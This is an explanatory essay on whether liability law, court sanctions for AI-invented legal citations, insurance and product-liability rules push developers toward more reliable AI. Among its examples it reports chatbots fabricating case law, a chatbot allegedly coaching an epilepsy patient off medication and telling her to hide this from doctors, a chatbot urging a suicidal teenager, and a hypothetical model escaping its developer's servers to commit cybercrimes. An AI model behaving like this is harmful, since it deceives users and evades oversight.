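# Liability, insurance and the demand for more reliable AI

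## How could liability make buyers pay for more reliable AI?

Liability law for accidents determines when the victim of a harm can collect money from whoever caused it. It is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and applies to artificial intelligence as it does to cars and medicines. When AI causes harm, the party that might have to pay is usually the developer, the company that trains a model, or the deployer, the business or professional who uses the model in their own work or product. Liability rules largely determine who bears the loss when a chatbot misleads a customer or a lawyer files a brief that cites a nonexistent court decision.

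Some people see in these losses a reason for optimism about AI safety. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe tolerates occasional mistakes because they can easily try again. A business that can lose a lawsuit, or a professional whom a court can fine, has more to lose from the same mistake. They will therefore pay more for a model with a lower error rate, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make the system fail. Developers want that money, so they build more accurate models. Insurers, who take over part of the loss for a fee, add to this pressure if they charge careless clients more. The result would be safer AI without government mandates or charitable funding.

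Some evidence suggests that errors worry businesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing their AI projects for fear of errors and malfunctions. This fits the first half of the argument, but it doesn't show that companies will pay for accuracy. The paper's lead author also works for a specialist AI insurer.

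### Why donors care about the answer

Foundations and private donors fund much AI safety research, and their grants achieve most where nobody else would have paid. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for debate about how to do the most good), argues that AI companies gain from some safety work because it protects their brand and helps prevent lawsuits and regulation. They fund this work until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. A donor who pays for such work therefore mostly replaces money that a company would have spent anyway. According to the post, this reasoning applies much less to research that bears on existential catastrophe and does little to protect a company's commercial interests.

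ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* starts from a similar premise, that AI companies have an incentive to prefer safety measures that also improve their finances. It argues for grants to academics and nonprofits because an independent funder can pay for other measures.

Markets can also be slow, which complicates the advice to leave profitable work to them. Mawby and Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, urge people to found companies that sell safety tools, while granting that markets are "terrible at pricing safety". They doubt that companies will automatically fill a profitable gap. Online payments date from the 1990s, they point out, but no card-processing service was really easy for programmers to use until Stripe in 2010. If they are right, early funding could still matter for a product that customers would eventually have bought.

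### How much a liable party spends on care

The argument needs an account of how much a party will spend to avoid a loss, and the economics of tort law has one. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the court's standard required. Lawyers call the money owed "damages". Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. (Defective products have tests of their own, among them the consumer expectations test, which turns on how safe an ordinary user would expect the product to be.)

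The most famous formula for how much care a court should require comes from a shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and Hand made its owner bear part of the loss. Under his formula, a party that skips adequate precautions is liable if B is less than P times L, where B is the burden of those precautions, P is the probability of an accident and L is the size of the injury.

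P times L is the expected loss, the average cost of the accident over many repetitions. In Hand's formula, a party either takes a precaution or skips it, but Shavell lets the amount spent on care vary. A party spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), the harm is *h*, and the total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Each extra dollar of care lowers the probability by less than the one before, so the total cost falls at first and then rises. Someone who has to pay for the harm aims for the lowest total, spending on care until the next dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss. For a deployer of AI, "care" might mean a better model or an employee who checks the output.

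Shavell shows that negligence and strict liability produce the same level of care if the court sets the negligence standard at the level that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and expected accidents. Under strict liability, a careful party still pays for the accidents that happen despite its precautions. It owes nothing for them under negligence, so Shavell concludes that it will engage in the risky activity too often.

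The choice between strict liability and negligence affects the demand for accuracy. Suppose a developer releases a model that makes fewer mistakes at the same price. A strictly liable deployer saves money as soon as it starts using the model. A deployer under negligence that already meets the courts' standard of care saves nothing in damages until judges come to expect the better model. Deployers also face pressure from clients, since a law firm can lose a client over an embarrassing court filing even if it met the legal standard of care.

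### What a lower error rate is worth

Courts now sanction lawyers who file fabricated citations, which are AI-generated references to court decisions or quotations that do not exist. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each one a law firm fails to catch before filing costs it $20,000 in fines, fee refunds and lost business, and that one brief in a hundred contains one. The expected loss is 1% of $20,000, or $200 per brief. A model that lowers the rate to 0.1% cuts the expected loss to $20, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $180 more per brief for it.

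| Error rate | Expected loss per brief | Value of the latest tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | |
| 0.1% | $20 | $180 |
| 0.01% | $2 | $18 |
| 0.001% | $0.20 | $1.80 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate is worth a tenth as much as the one before. Once the rate is 0.1%, a perfect model would be worth only another $20 a brief to this firm.

The law firm would still pay for much more reliability than an ordinary user would. Suppose a wrong answer costs someone at home $20 in wasted time. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% is then worth 18 cents per answer to that person. Because the firm's loss is a thousand times larger, a tenfold cut is worth that little to it only at the fourth step, from 0.001% to 0.0001%. This is the strongest argument that liable businesses can get developers to keep improving reliability well past the point where consumers would have stopped caring.

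A developer can also spread the expense of research over many sales, since it does the research only once. If law firms together used one model for a million briefs a year, cutting its error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would be worth $18 million a year to them, and cutting it further to 0.001% would be worth another $1.8 million a year.

The value of each further tenfold cut in errors stops falling only if the loss from each error grows. If a fabricated citation cost $200,000 by the time the error rate had reached 0.1%, the next tenfold cut would again be worth $180 a brief. The loss might grow because judges lose patience and raise the penalties, or because firms come to trust the better model, give it bigger cases and check its work less.

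### From the buyer's loss to the developer's budget

None of this improves a model until a developer finds it profitable to respond. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this step as a game between one developer and several competing businesses that use its language model. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each agency over an access fee. The agencies may add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

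In the basic version, only the agencies bear the cost of accidents; the developer pays no damages and its reputation does not suffer. The developer still has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves its customers money and it can bargain for part of the saving. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and gains partly at its rivals' expense. The developer, by contrast, may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of its improvements. In the law firm example, a developer that could collect only half of the $180 would invest as if the improvement were worth $90. These results apply to an idealised market and do not establish how real contracts divide the gain.

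In Tsoy's model, a business's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained AI model, *b* sets the size of the added cost from imperfect training, and β reflects how easily the AI model learns. Cutting that added cost tenfold takes 10^(1/β) times as much data. If β were one half, that would be a hundred times the data and, since spending is proportional to data in Tsoy's model, a hundred times the spending. Each further tenfold cut would then be worth a tenth as much to a law firm as the last one, while the developer would pay a hundred times as much for it. One half is an arbitrary choice, and a better training method could change the figures, but under assumptions like these the developer's costs quickly outgrow what buyers would pay for further improvement.

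### What insurance adds

Many businesses insure against part of such losses. They pay the insurer a price, called the premium, and the insurer pays claims up to a maximum, called the policy limit. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the policy. A law firm whose policy excludes AI errors would pay the $20,000 itself.

Insurance could easily weaken the incentive to take care, because someone who no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it. This is called moral hazard. A firm that files 1,000 briefs a year at a 1% error rate can expect ten fabricated citations and $200,000 in losses. Full cover priced to match those losses would cost $200,000. If the firm moves to a model with a 0.1% error rate and the insurer can see the change, the insurer can lower the premium to $20,000. The firm then saves $180,000, the same amount it would have saved without insurance.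 If the insurer cannot see the change and still charges $200,000, the better model saves the firm nothing.

Shavell's analysis has the same structure. When insurers can observe care and price it, insured parties choose the efficient amount. Otherwise, they do best with partial cover, because bearing some of the risk gives them a reason to take care. If our law firm had to pay the first $5,000 of every loss, cutting the chance of a loss from 1% to 0.1% would still be worth $45 a brief to it, even if the insurer couldn't observe the improvement.

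Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other tools that insurers have against moral hazard. Insurers can monitor a client, make cover conditional on particular safety practices, or refuse a claim when the client has broken the policy's terms. Trout asks when these efforts more than offset the carelessness that insurance causes, so that there is less harm than under liability alone.

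*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI, predicts that insurance premiums in a mature market will depend on specific safety practices. It notes that large technology companies already advertise their safety measures to distinguish themselves from competitors. Fire safety offers a precedent. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), fire insurers in 1896 founded the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that still drafts model fire codes for the United States, and insurers reinforce those codes by grading how strictly each community enforces them. Fire insurers can inspect a building, but CSIS reports that AI insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether clients have the safeguards they claim.

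### Errors, misuse and losses too large to pay

"Safety" covers more than accuracy, and the argument could succeed for one part of it and fail for another. The law firm's problem is ordinary error. The business that chooses the AI also suffers when the AI is wrong, and it can roughly estimate the cost. Tsoy's formal model covers only "lower-impact errors" and excludes catastrophic risks.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. An error rate does not measure it, since a model could cite every case correctly and still write a fraudulent letter for anyone who asked. The paying customer also usually doesn't suffer the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people using AI to make sexual images of others without consent, which causes the victims psychological and social harm. According to the same report, companies have weaker incentives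 to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Insurance is also limited because people cannot insure themselves against the consequences of their own intentional attacks. As Trout puts it, "Insurers will never replace the police." However, Tsoy includes a model's refusal to assist with misconduct among the properties that more safety training can improve. Some of what businesses buy to protect themselves might therefore also make misuse harder.

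Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely but very large loss. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes to other servers while its developer is still testing it and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. In principle, the rule of efficient care still applies. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion loss is an expected loss of $100,000, which would justify spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company that could not cover the full damages "judgment-proof", and such a company has too little of its own money at stake to make that spending worthwhile.

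## What have sanctions for invented citations changed?

Legal practice is a good place to test the argument against real cases, because few other AI errors leave as detailed a public record as fabricated citations do. When a judge finds one, they usually write an order that records who filed it, how it got into the brief and what the lawyer has to pay.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to six-figure penalties

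The first high-profile case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in a New York federal court. One of the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because, he said, his firm's subscription to a legal database gave him limited access to federal decisions. A colleague signed and filed the brief without checking it. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of such incidents, lists at least six nonexistent decisions cited in the brief. When the judge and opposing counsel questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He faulted them for failing to check the research and for defending it once others had raised doubts.

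More than two and a half years later, fines could still be small. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the court asked for an explanation, Hersh said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, without mentioning AI. Under further questioning, she named six sources, two of them AI products, and said she had used AI only to organize her arguments. The judges did not believe her. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that she had checked none of it. Elrod added that a more candid answer would probably have led to a lighter penalty.

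The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, was much harsher a month later. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for three appeals, plus double its court costs. Their briefs contained over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. When the court ordered them to say whether they had used AI and how they checked their citations, they replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it. Bush chose $15,000 partly because the misconduct ran through three appeals and partly because he thought the continuing stream of similar cases proved that smaller fines were inadequate.

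The largest penalty so far against US lawyers in Charlotin's database comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The judge, Mark Clarke, permanently dismissed their clients' claims. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* divides the $110,204 penalty into a $15,500 fine and $94,704 for the defendants' legal fees, so about 86% of it compensated the other side for work the briefs had caused. The ABA Journal reports that Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", and it is a poor guide to the penalty for a typical mistake.

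Large firms make these mistakes too. In April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a federal judge for about three dozen errors. Some were reportedly fake passages attributed to real cases, and the firm blamed some others on clerical mistakes, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins also apologized for an error while defending Anthropic in a copyright suit. One of its lawyers had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a citation to a real journal, and Claude supplied a fake title and authors.

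Some judges now impose more than financial penalties. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A New York judge ended a case because of false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

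### Courts blame the lawyer for not checking

In *Mata*, *Fletcher* and *Whiting*, the judges blamed the lawyers for failing to check their filings and for how they behaved once someone noticed, and gave little weight to which tool they had used. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the *Whiting* court never found that AI had produced the citations. The court didn't have to, because Judge Bush adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation, whatever its source, that the lawyer has not personally read and verified.

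In May 2026, a judge fined a Louisiana lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course after finding seven false or misrepresented quotations in his filing. Claude had written the draft, and the lawyer's law clerk had found fabricated quotations in it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyer then asked Claude to fix the errors and filed the result without reading it.

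Paying for a professional product usually doesn't excuse invented citations either. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind the legal database Westlaw. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, quotes the Sixth Circuit's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Good intentions may not help. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer who said she had never meant to mislead anyone, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains that the rule the court applied sets an objective standard for conduct.

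Charlotin lists an exception, *Gharavi v. Google*, in which a federal judge in California refused in January 2026 to sanction a lawyer over a nonexistent Wisconsin case. The judge attributed the error to the research service Bloomberg Law and found that the lawyer had not acted recklessly or in bad faith. If many judges reasoned this way, a law firm could protect itself by subscribing to a respected service, even one that made as many mistakes as a cheap chatbot.

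The usual rule works much like negligence, and the precaution it requires is reading the cited decisions. A lawyer who reads them all can avoid sanctions with any model. A more accurate model gives that lawyer fewer mistakes to correct, but it does not lower the expected fine, which is already close to zero. The fines mainly give lawyers who skip the reading a reason to buy a more accurate model, since fewer of their invented citations will then reach a judge.

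The American Bar Association's ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, gives firms more scope to benefit from better tools. As Vaquill AI quotes it, the right level of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A firm that trusted this guidance could save staff time by checking a reliable tool's output less closely. But if the firm missed an invented citation, it might face a judge who took the stricter view in *Whiting*.

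Most courts have relied on existing rules. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after receiving 13 public comments, many of which argued that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate papers. One state, however, changed its rules in 2026 so that filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

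Some courts make lawyers label AI-assisted work so that judges know which briefs to double-check. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, expects such rules to fail. He argues in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that AI is entering almost all the software lawyers use, so a diligent lawyer would have to label everything.

Oregon's Court of Appeals has come closest to setting standard fines for invented citations. In a December 2025 decision quoted by Law&Crime, it fined lawyers $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each made-up quotation or false account of the law. At these rates, a lawyer who cited 15 invented cases could have owed $16,500 in March 2026, but the court reduced the fine to $10,000 because of his serious health problems, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated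 cases*. The state's Supreme Court first addressed the problem in June, when it dismissed a petition because of false citations, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

### What the counts include

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had listed 2,184 cases worldwide by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Two days later, Vaquill AI downloaded his data and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases, lawyers for 587, and others, such as expert witnesses and judges, for about 20. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

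The United States has far more recorded cases than other countries. In June 2026, it had 1,116 of the 1,600 cases worldwide, while Canada had 173, Australia 74 and Britain 59, according to the Straits Times. These numbers partly reflect who sends in reports, since Charlotin's list is crowd-sourced.

The database grew much faster in early 2026 than in 2025, but its growth has since leveled off. The table combines Charlotin's totals with two earlier ones from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

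| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

An entry in Charlotin's database usually means that a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions, and does not try to track every fake citation. Fakes that nobody notices are also missing. In one Kansas case, the judge did not establish whether the brief contained any fabrications, but Charlotin's citation-checking software found at least two.

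An entry also doesn't have to involve a penalty. In a copy of the database from early 2026, 21 of the 50 most recent decisions, dated 9 to 23 January, ended in a warning. Vaquill AI found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 American entries for lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the sums include both fines and opponents' legal fees. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction, which could matter more to a lawyer than the money.

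The median can be roughly compared with the $20,000 that the hypothetical law firm lost on each fabricated citation. If the firm expected to lose $3,000 instead, cutting the share of briefs with a fabricated citation from 1% to 0.1% would be worth $27 a brief rather than $180. If judges and opponents noticed only half of the fabrications, the reduction would be worth $13.50 a brief. These figures understate what the firm has at stake because they leave out lost clients, wasted hours and the risk of suspension. But court-ordered payments alone give most firms only a modest reason to pay for a better model.

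### How often legal research tools get the law wrong

Law firms can buy research tools designed to avoid inventing cases. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of real decisions and gives the most relevant ones to a language model, which writes its answer from them. This makes the model less likely to invent a case, but it can still misread a real one or cite it for a point it does not support.

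The best-known test of these tools is *Hallucination-Free?* by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They put about 200 legal questions to three commercial products (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4 for comparison. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its cited source did not support it. The UNC Law Library puts the study's hallucination rates for tools that use retrieval at 17% to 33%.

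These rates do not measure how many filed briefs would contain a fabricated citation, because many of the errors involved real cases and some questions deliberately included a false premise, which made the test harder than ordinary use. Magesh and colleagues ran the test in 2024, on models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. It showed that retrieval did not solve the problem then, but a firm choosing a tool in late 2026 cannot learn from it how often today's products fail.

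Court records from 2025 and 2026 confirm that professional tools still produce errors, but don't show how often. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 database entries for American lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. The database doesn't record how often lawyers use each tool, so ChatGPT might appear most often because it makes more mistakes or because more lawyers use it. The data alone therefore don't establish that specialized legal tools are more reliable, although The Straits Times reports that they suggest this.

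The kind of error may also be changing. Elrod observes that false quotations and misstatements attributed to real cases now often replace wholly invented cases. Blaze News reports a worldwide tally of about 1,500 instances of fabricated case law, 750 of misrepresented case law and 500 of false quotations. A clerk can catch an invented case by looking it up, but catching a misrepresented one requires reading and understanding the decision.

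### Do the sanctions deter?

Some judges doubt that sanctions have deterred lawyers from filing invented citations. Elrod writes that the problem is getting worse despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges, and Bush said much the same about small fines. The histories of two lawyers offer some support for this view. In 2025, a Texas judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in an earlier case but chose not to fine her, trusting that she had learned her lesson. A lower court suspended one of the two lawyers in *Whiting* for five years, for lying to a judge, while he was still briefing the appeals.

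Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found five lawyers who appeared more than once. One appeared in four cases within 30 days. He may have made some of those filings before any court had punished him, since sanctions often come months after a filing. For the same reason, the heavier penalties of early 2026 would take time to affect Charlotin's totals.

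The total number of briefs with fabricated citations cannot show by itself whether sanctions work, because the number of AI-assisted briefs also changes. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% contain a fabricated citation, which makes 1,000 bad briefs. The next year they file 300,000, and fear of sanctions makes them careful enough to halve the rate. The number of bad briefs still rises to 1,500.

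Better detection could also raise the count, because judges and opponents now know what to look for. eDiscovery Today doubts this explanation and asks why nobody has found a large number of cases from 2023 and 2024. But Charlotin collects court decisions, not briefs, so a fake citation that nobody noticed in 2024 left no decision to find now.

People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison with lawyers. They can use many of the same chatbots, but they have no law license to lose, and judges often let them off with a warning. If sanctions had made lawyers much more careful, lawyers' share of new cases should have fallen. Pfefferkorn's data from October 2025 had 114 cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people without a lawyer, a lawyers' share of 42%. Subtracting her figures from Vaquill AI's count a year later leaves 473 new lawyer cases and 725 others, a share of 39%. This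 small drop could easily come from differences in how the two sources sorted the cases. Lawyers may also have taken up AI faster than the public, which would hide a real improvement. Still, the comparison shows no sign of a large deterrent effect.

The recent leveling off is equally ambiguous. In April 2026 Charlotin told KIOS that the rate was still rising, but since mid-May he has added about five cases a day on average, the same as in the previous five months. Lawyers may have become more careful, models may have improved, or judges may have grown tired of writing about a familiar problem.

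Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same citation checker over random samples of briefs from each year since 2022. This would measure how many briefs contain fakes, whether or not a judge noticed, and comparing the results with Charlotin's list would show how much detection had improved. To find out whether AI-assisted briefs had become less likely to contain fakes, researchers would also need to know how many lawyers used AI, which they could learn from surveys or vendors' records. They could test the effect of penalties in Oregon. If the penalties work, the share of briefs with fake citations should have fallen faster in its Court of Appeals after December 2025 than in similar courts that set no penalty per citation.

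### What law firms have bought

There is little public evidence on whether sanctions have led lawyers to spend money on more reliable AI, because court orders record what a lawyer did wrong but seldom mention what the firm bought afterwards. That spending matters more to the wider argument than whether lawyers became more careful.

The tools named in the orders don't suggest a move to other vendors. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases (53%) where Pfefferkorn could identify a tool, and in about 49% of such cases that Vaquill AI counted a year later. The second group includes most of the first, and neither would include firms that switched to a better tool and stopped making mistakes, so the figures can't rule out a change among careful firms.

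Marketing is better evidence that lawyers want accuracy. Some vendors advertised their tools as "hallucination-free" before Magesh and colleagues tested them, probably because they expected the claim to win customers. But the researchers found high error rates in every product they tested, which few law firms could have discovered for themselves. If buyers cannot measure accuracy, they may pay for any tool advertised as accurate, and a vendor then gains little by spending more on the model.

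Many of the lawyers caught citing invented cases also have little money to spend. Pfefferkorn found that half of the firms in her sample were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. This suggests that much of the pressure from sanctions falls on firms with small research budgets, like the one in *Mata*. It does not prove that small firms are more careless, because they make up much of the profession. Most American cases in the database involve people representing themselves, who may be relying on a free chatbot.

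Citation checkers are a more natural purchase, since courts fault lawyers for failing to check their citations. Charlotin has built one called PelAIkan and offers visitors to his database a demonstration, and Vaquill AI publishes guides to verifying citations alongside its articles on sanctions. Such products can reduce the number of fakes that reach a judge without making any language model more accurate. A simple checker looks up whether each case exists, so it can catch invented cases, the most common error, but not real cases that the brief misrepresents. Some of the money firms spend because of sanctions will therefore go to software companies and to staff who read cases, rather than to AI developers.

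Malpractice insurers could add to the pressure. Their policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions, so lawyers pay those themselves. But if a court dismisses a claim because of fake citations, as it did in *Couvrette*, the client may sue the lawyer for the value of the lost case, and the insurer may have to pay. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask law firms which AI tools they use and who checks the output. Their application forms would show whether they ask, but the answers would change what firms buy only if insurers charged lower premiums to firms with good checks or refused to cover firms without them.

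## What standard does product liability set for AI?

When a judge fines a lawyer for citing a case that a chatbot invented, the chatbot's developer pays nothing. Developers usually pay only if someone sues them. Product liability is the part of tort law that lets people claim from the maker of a defective product, even if they have no contract with the maker. The harms at issue have also become much more serious, and Trout and colleagues trace the worst AI incidents from made-up refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

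Under American product liability law, a developer generally owes damages only if its product was defective, and a product can hurt people without being defective. A developer that owed damages for every harmful mistake would have a strong reason to pursue error rates near zero.

### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, summarized product liability law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* of 1998. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a soda bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. It has a design defect if the design itself is needlessly dangerous. It has a warning defect if the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

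The rule for manufacturing defects is the closest to a standard of perfection, because the maker of a cracked bottle pays for the injuries it causes even if the maker took every possible care. If courts treated false answers the same way, a developer would pay for each one that injured somebody, however rare they were. A victim could argue that the developer intended the model to give true answers, so a false one departs from the intended design. But a false answer is more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, because it came from the same model that gave other users true answers, and nothing went wrong in making that user's copy.

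Failure-to-warn claims give developers little reason to improve the model itself, since they can address many of these claims by adding a one-sentence disclaimer below the text box. But a warning does not excuse a design that the maker could easily have made safer. Most of the pressure to build better models therefore has to come from design-defect claims, which American courts judge by two tests.

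### The safety that users expect

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A kitchen knife passes because everybody expects it to cut. Most people who use chatbots have seen them make a mistake, and developers remind them that answers may be wrong. If users know that a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong, a typical wrong answer is no worse than they expected, and the test gives the developer little reason to reduce the error rate further.

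The test becomes more demanding when users do not expect the danger. Somebody who expects a chatbot to get a date wrong may not expect it to encourage a suicidal teenager. Expectations can also rise. If models improve until people stop checking their answers, an error rate that once passed the test could later fail it.

Advertising can raise expectations too. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and that they also object to its presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". These are mainly claims about deception, and a company can avoid them by making its product safer or by promising less.

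California limits the consumer expectations test to dangers that people can judge from everyday experience. Its Supreme Court set that limit in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's wheel assembly behaved in a crash. A jury might know from experience that a chatbot should not urge a child to die. It is less likely to know how well a chatbot should detect a delusion that builds up over months of conversation. For questions like that, California courts use the risk-benefit test.

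### What a better design could have achieved

The risk-utility test compares the product with a safer version that the maker could have sold. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court listed what a jury may weigh: how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users. The test is close to Hand's formula for negligence, applied to a design. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

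Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a chatbot answers 100 million questions about medicines a year. One answer in a million leads to an injury, and the average injury costs $500,000, so the yearly harm is $50 million. A safeguard that prevented half of the injuries would save $25 million a year. If it cost $10 million a year, a developer that left it out would be selling a defective product. If the developer adds it, and the next safeguard would cost $60 million a year and prevent another 40 injuries, worth $20 million, the developer can leave that one out. The 50 people who are still injured each year can't recover damages under this test.

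A safeguard can block useful answers as well as harmful ones, and a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, shows how hard it can be to weigh that loss. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan, which no doctor had approved, to cut her seizure medicine to zero over roughly 25 days, and urged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes their argument that a safer design was available. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but they give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents say that prescription advice deserved the same limit as copyrighted text.

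Their argument shows that OpenAI could have written a firm rule, but not that the rule would have done more good than harm. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and a ban on all guidance about prescriptions would turn away some who have harmless questions. A narrower rule, such as refusing to give anyone a schedule for coming off seizure medicine, would be easier to defend as a reasonable alternative.

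The risk-utility test can push developers beyond current practice, because following industry custom is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. *The T.J. Hooper* was not a product case, but courts treat industry custom in much the same way in product cases, as relevant but not conclusive evidence of what is reasonable.

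A rival's product can serve as the safer alternative. If one developer sells a model that gives half as many dangerous answers at the same price and is just as useful, people hurt by a competitor's model can cite that model as the alternative. This puts more pressure on developers that lag behind than on the leader, because plaintiffs suing the leader have to show that an unused method would have worked. Even the leader might have trouble defending an old model that it kept selling beside a safer new one. OpenAI has emphasized that Wan used GPT-4o, a model it has since withdrawn, and that newer models are better at recognizing urgent situations.

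### *Garcia* and the line between design and content

The most important American ruling so far came from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, at 14, and spent much of his time with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His parents noticed he had become withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. Setzer killed himself in February 2024, moments after the chatbot urged him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

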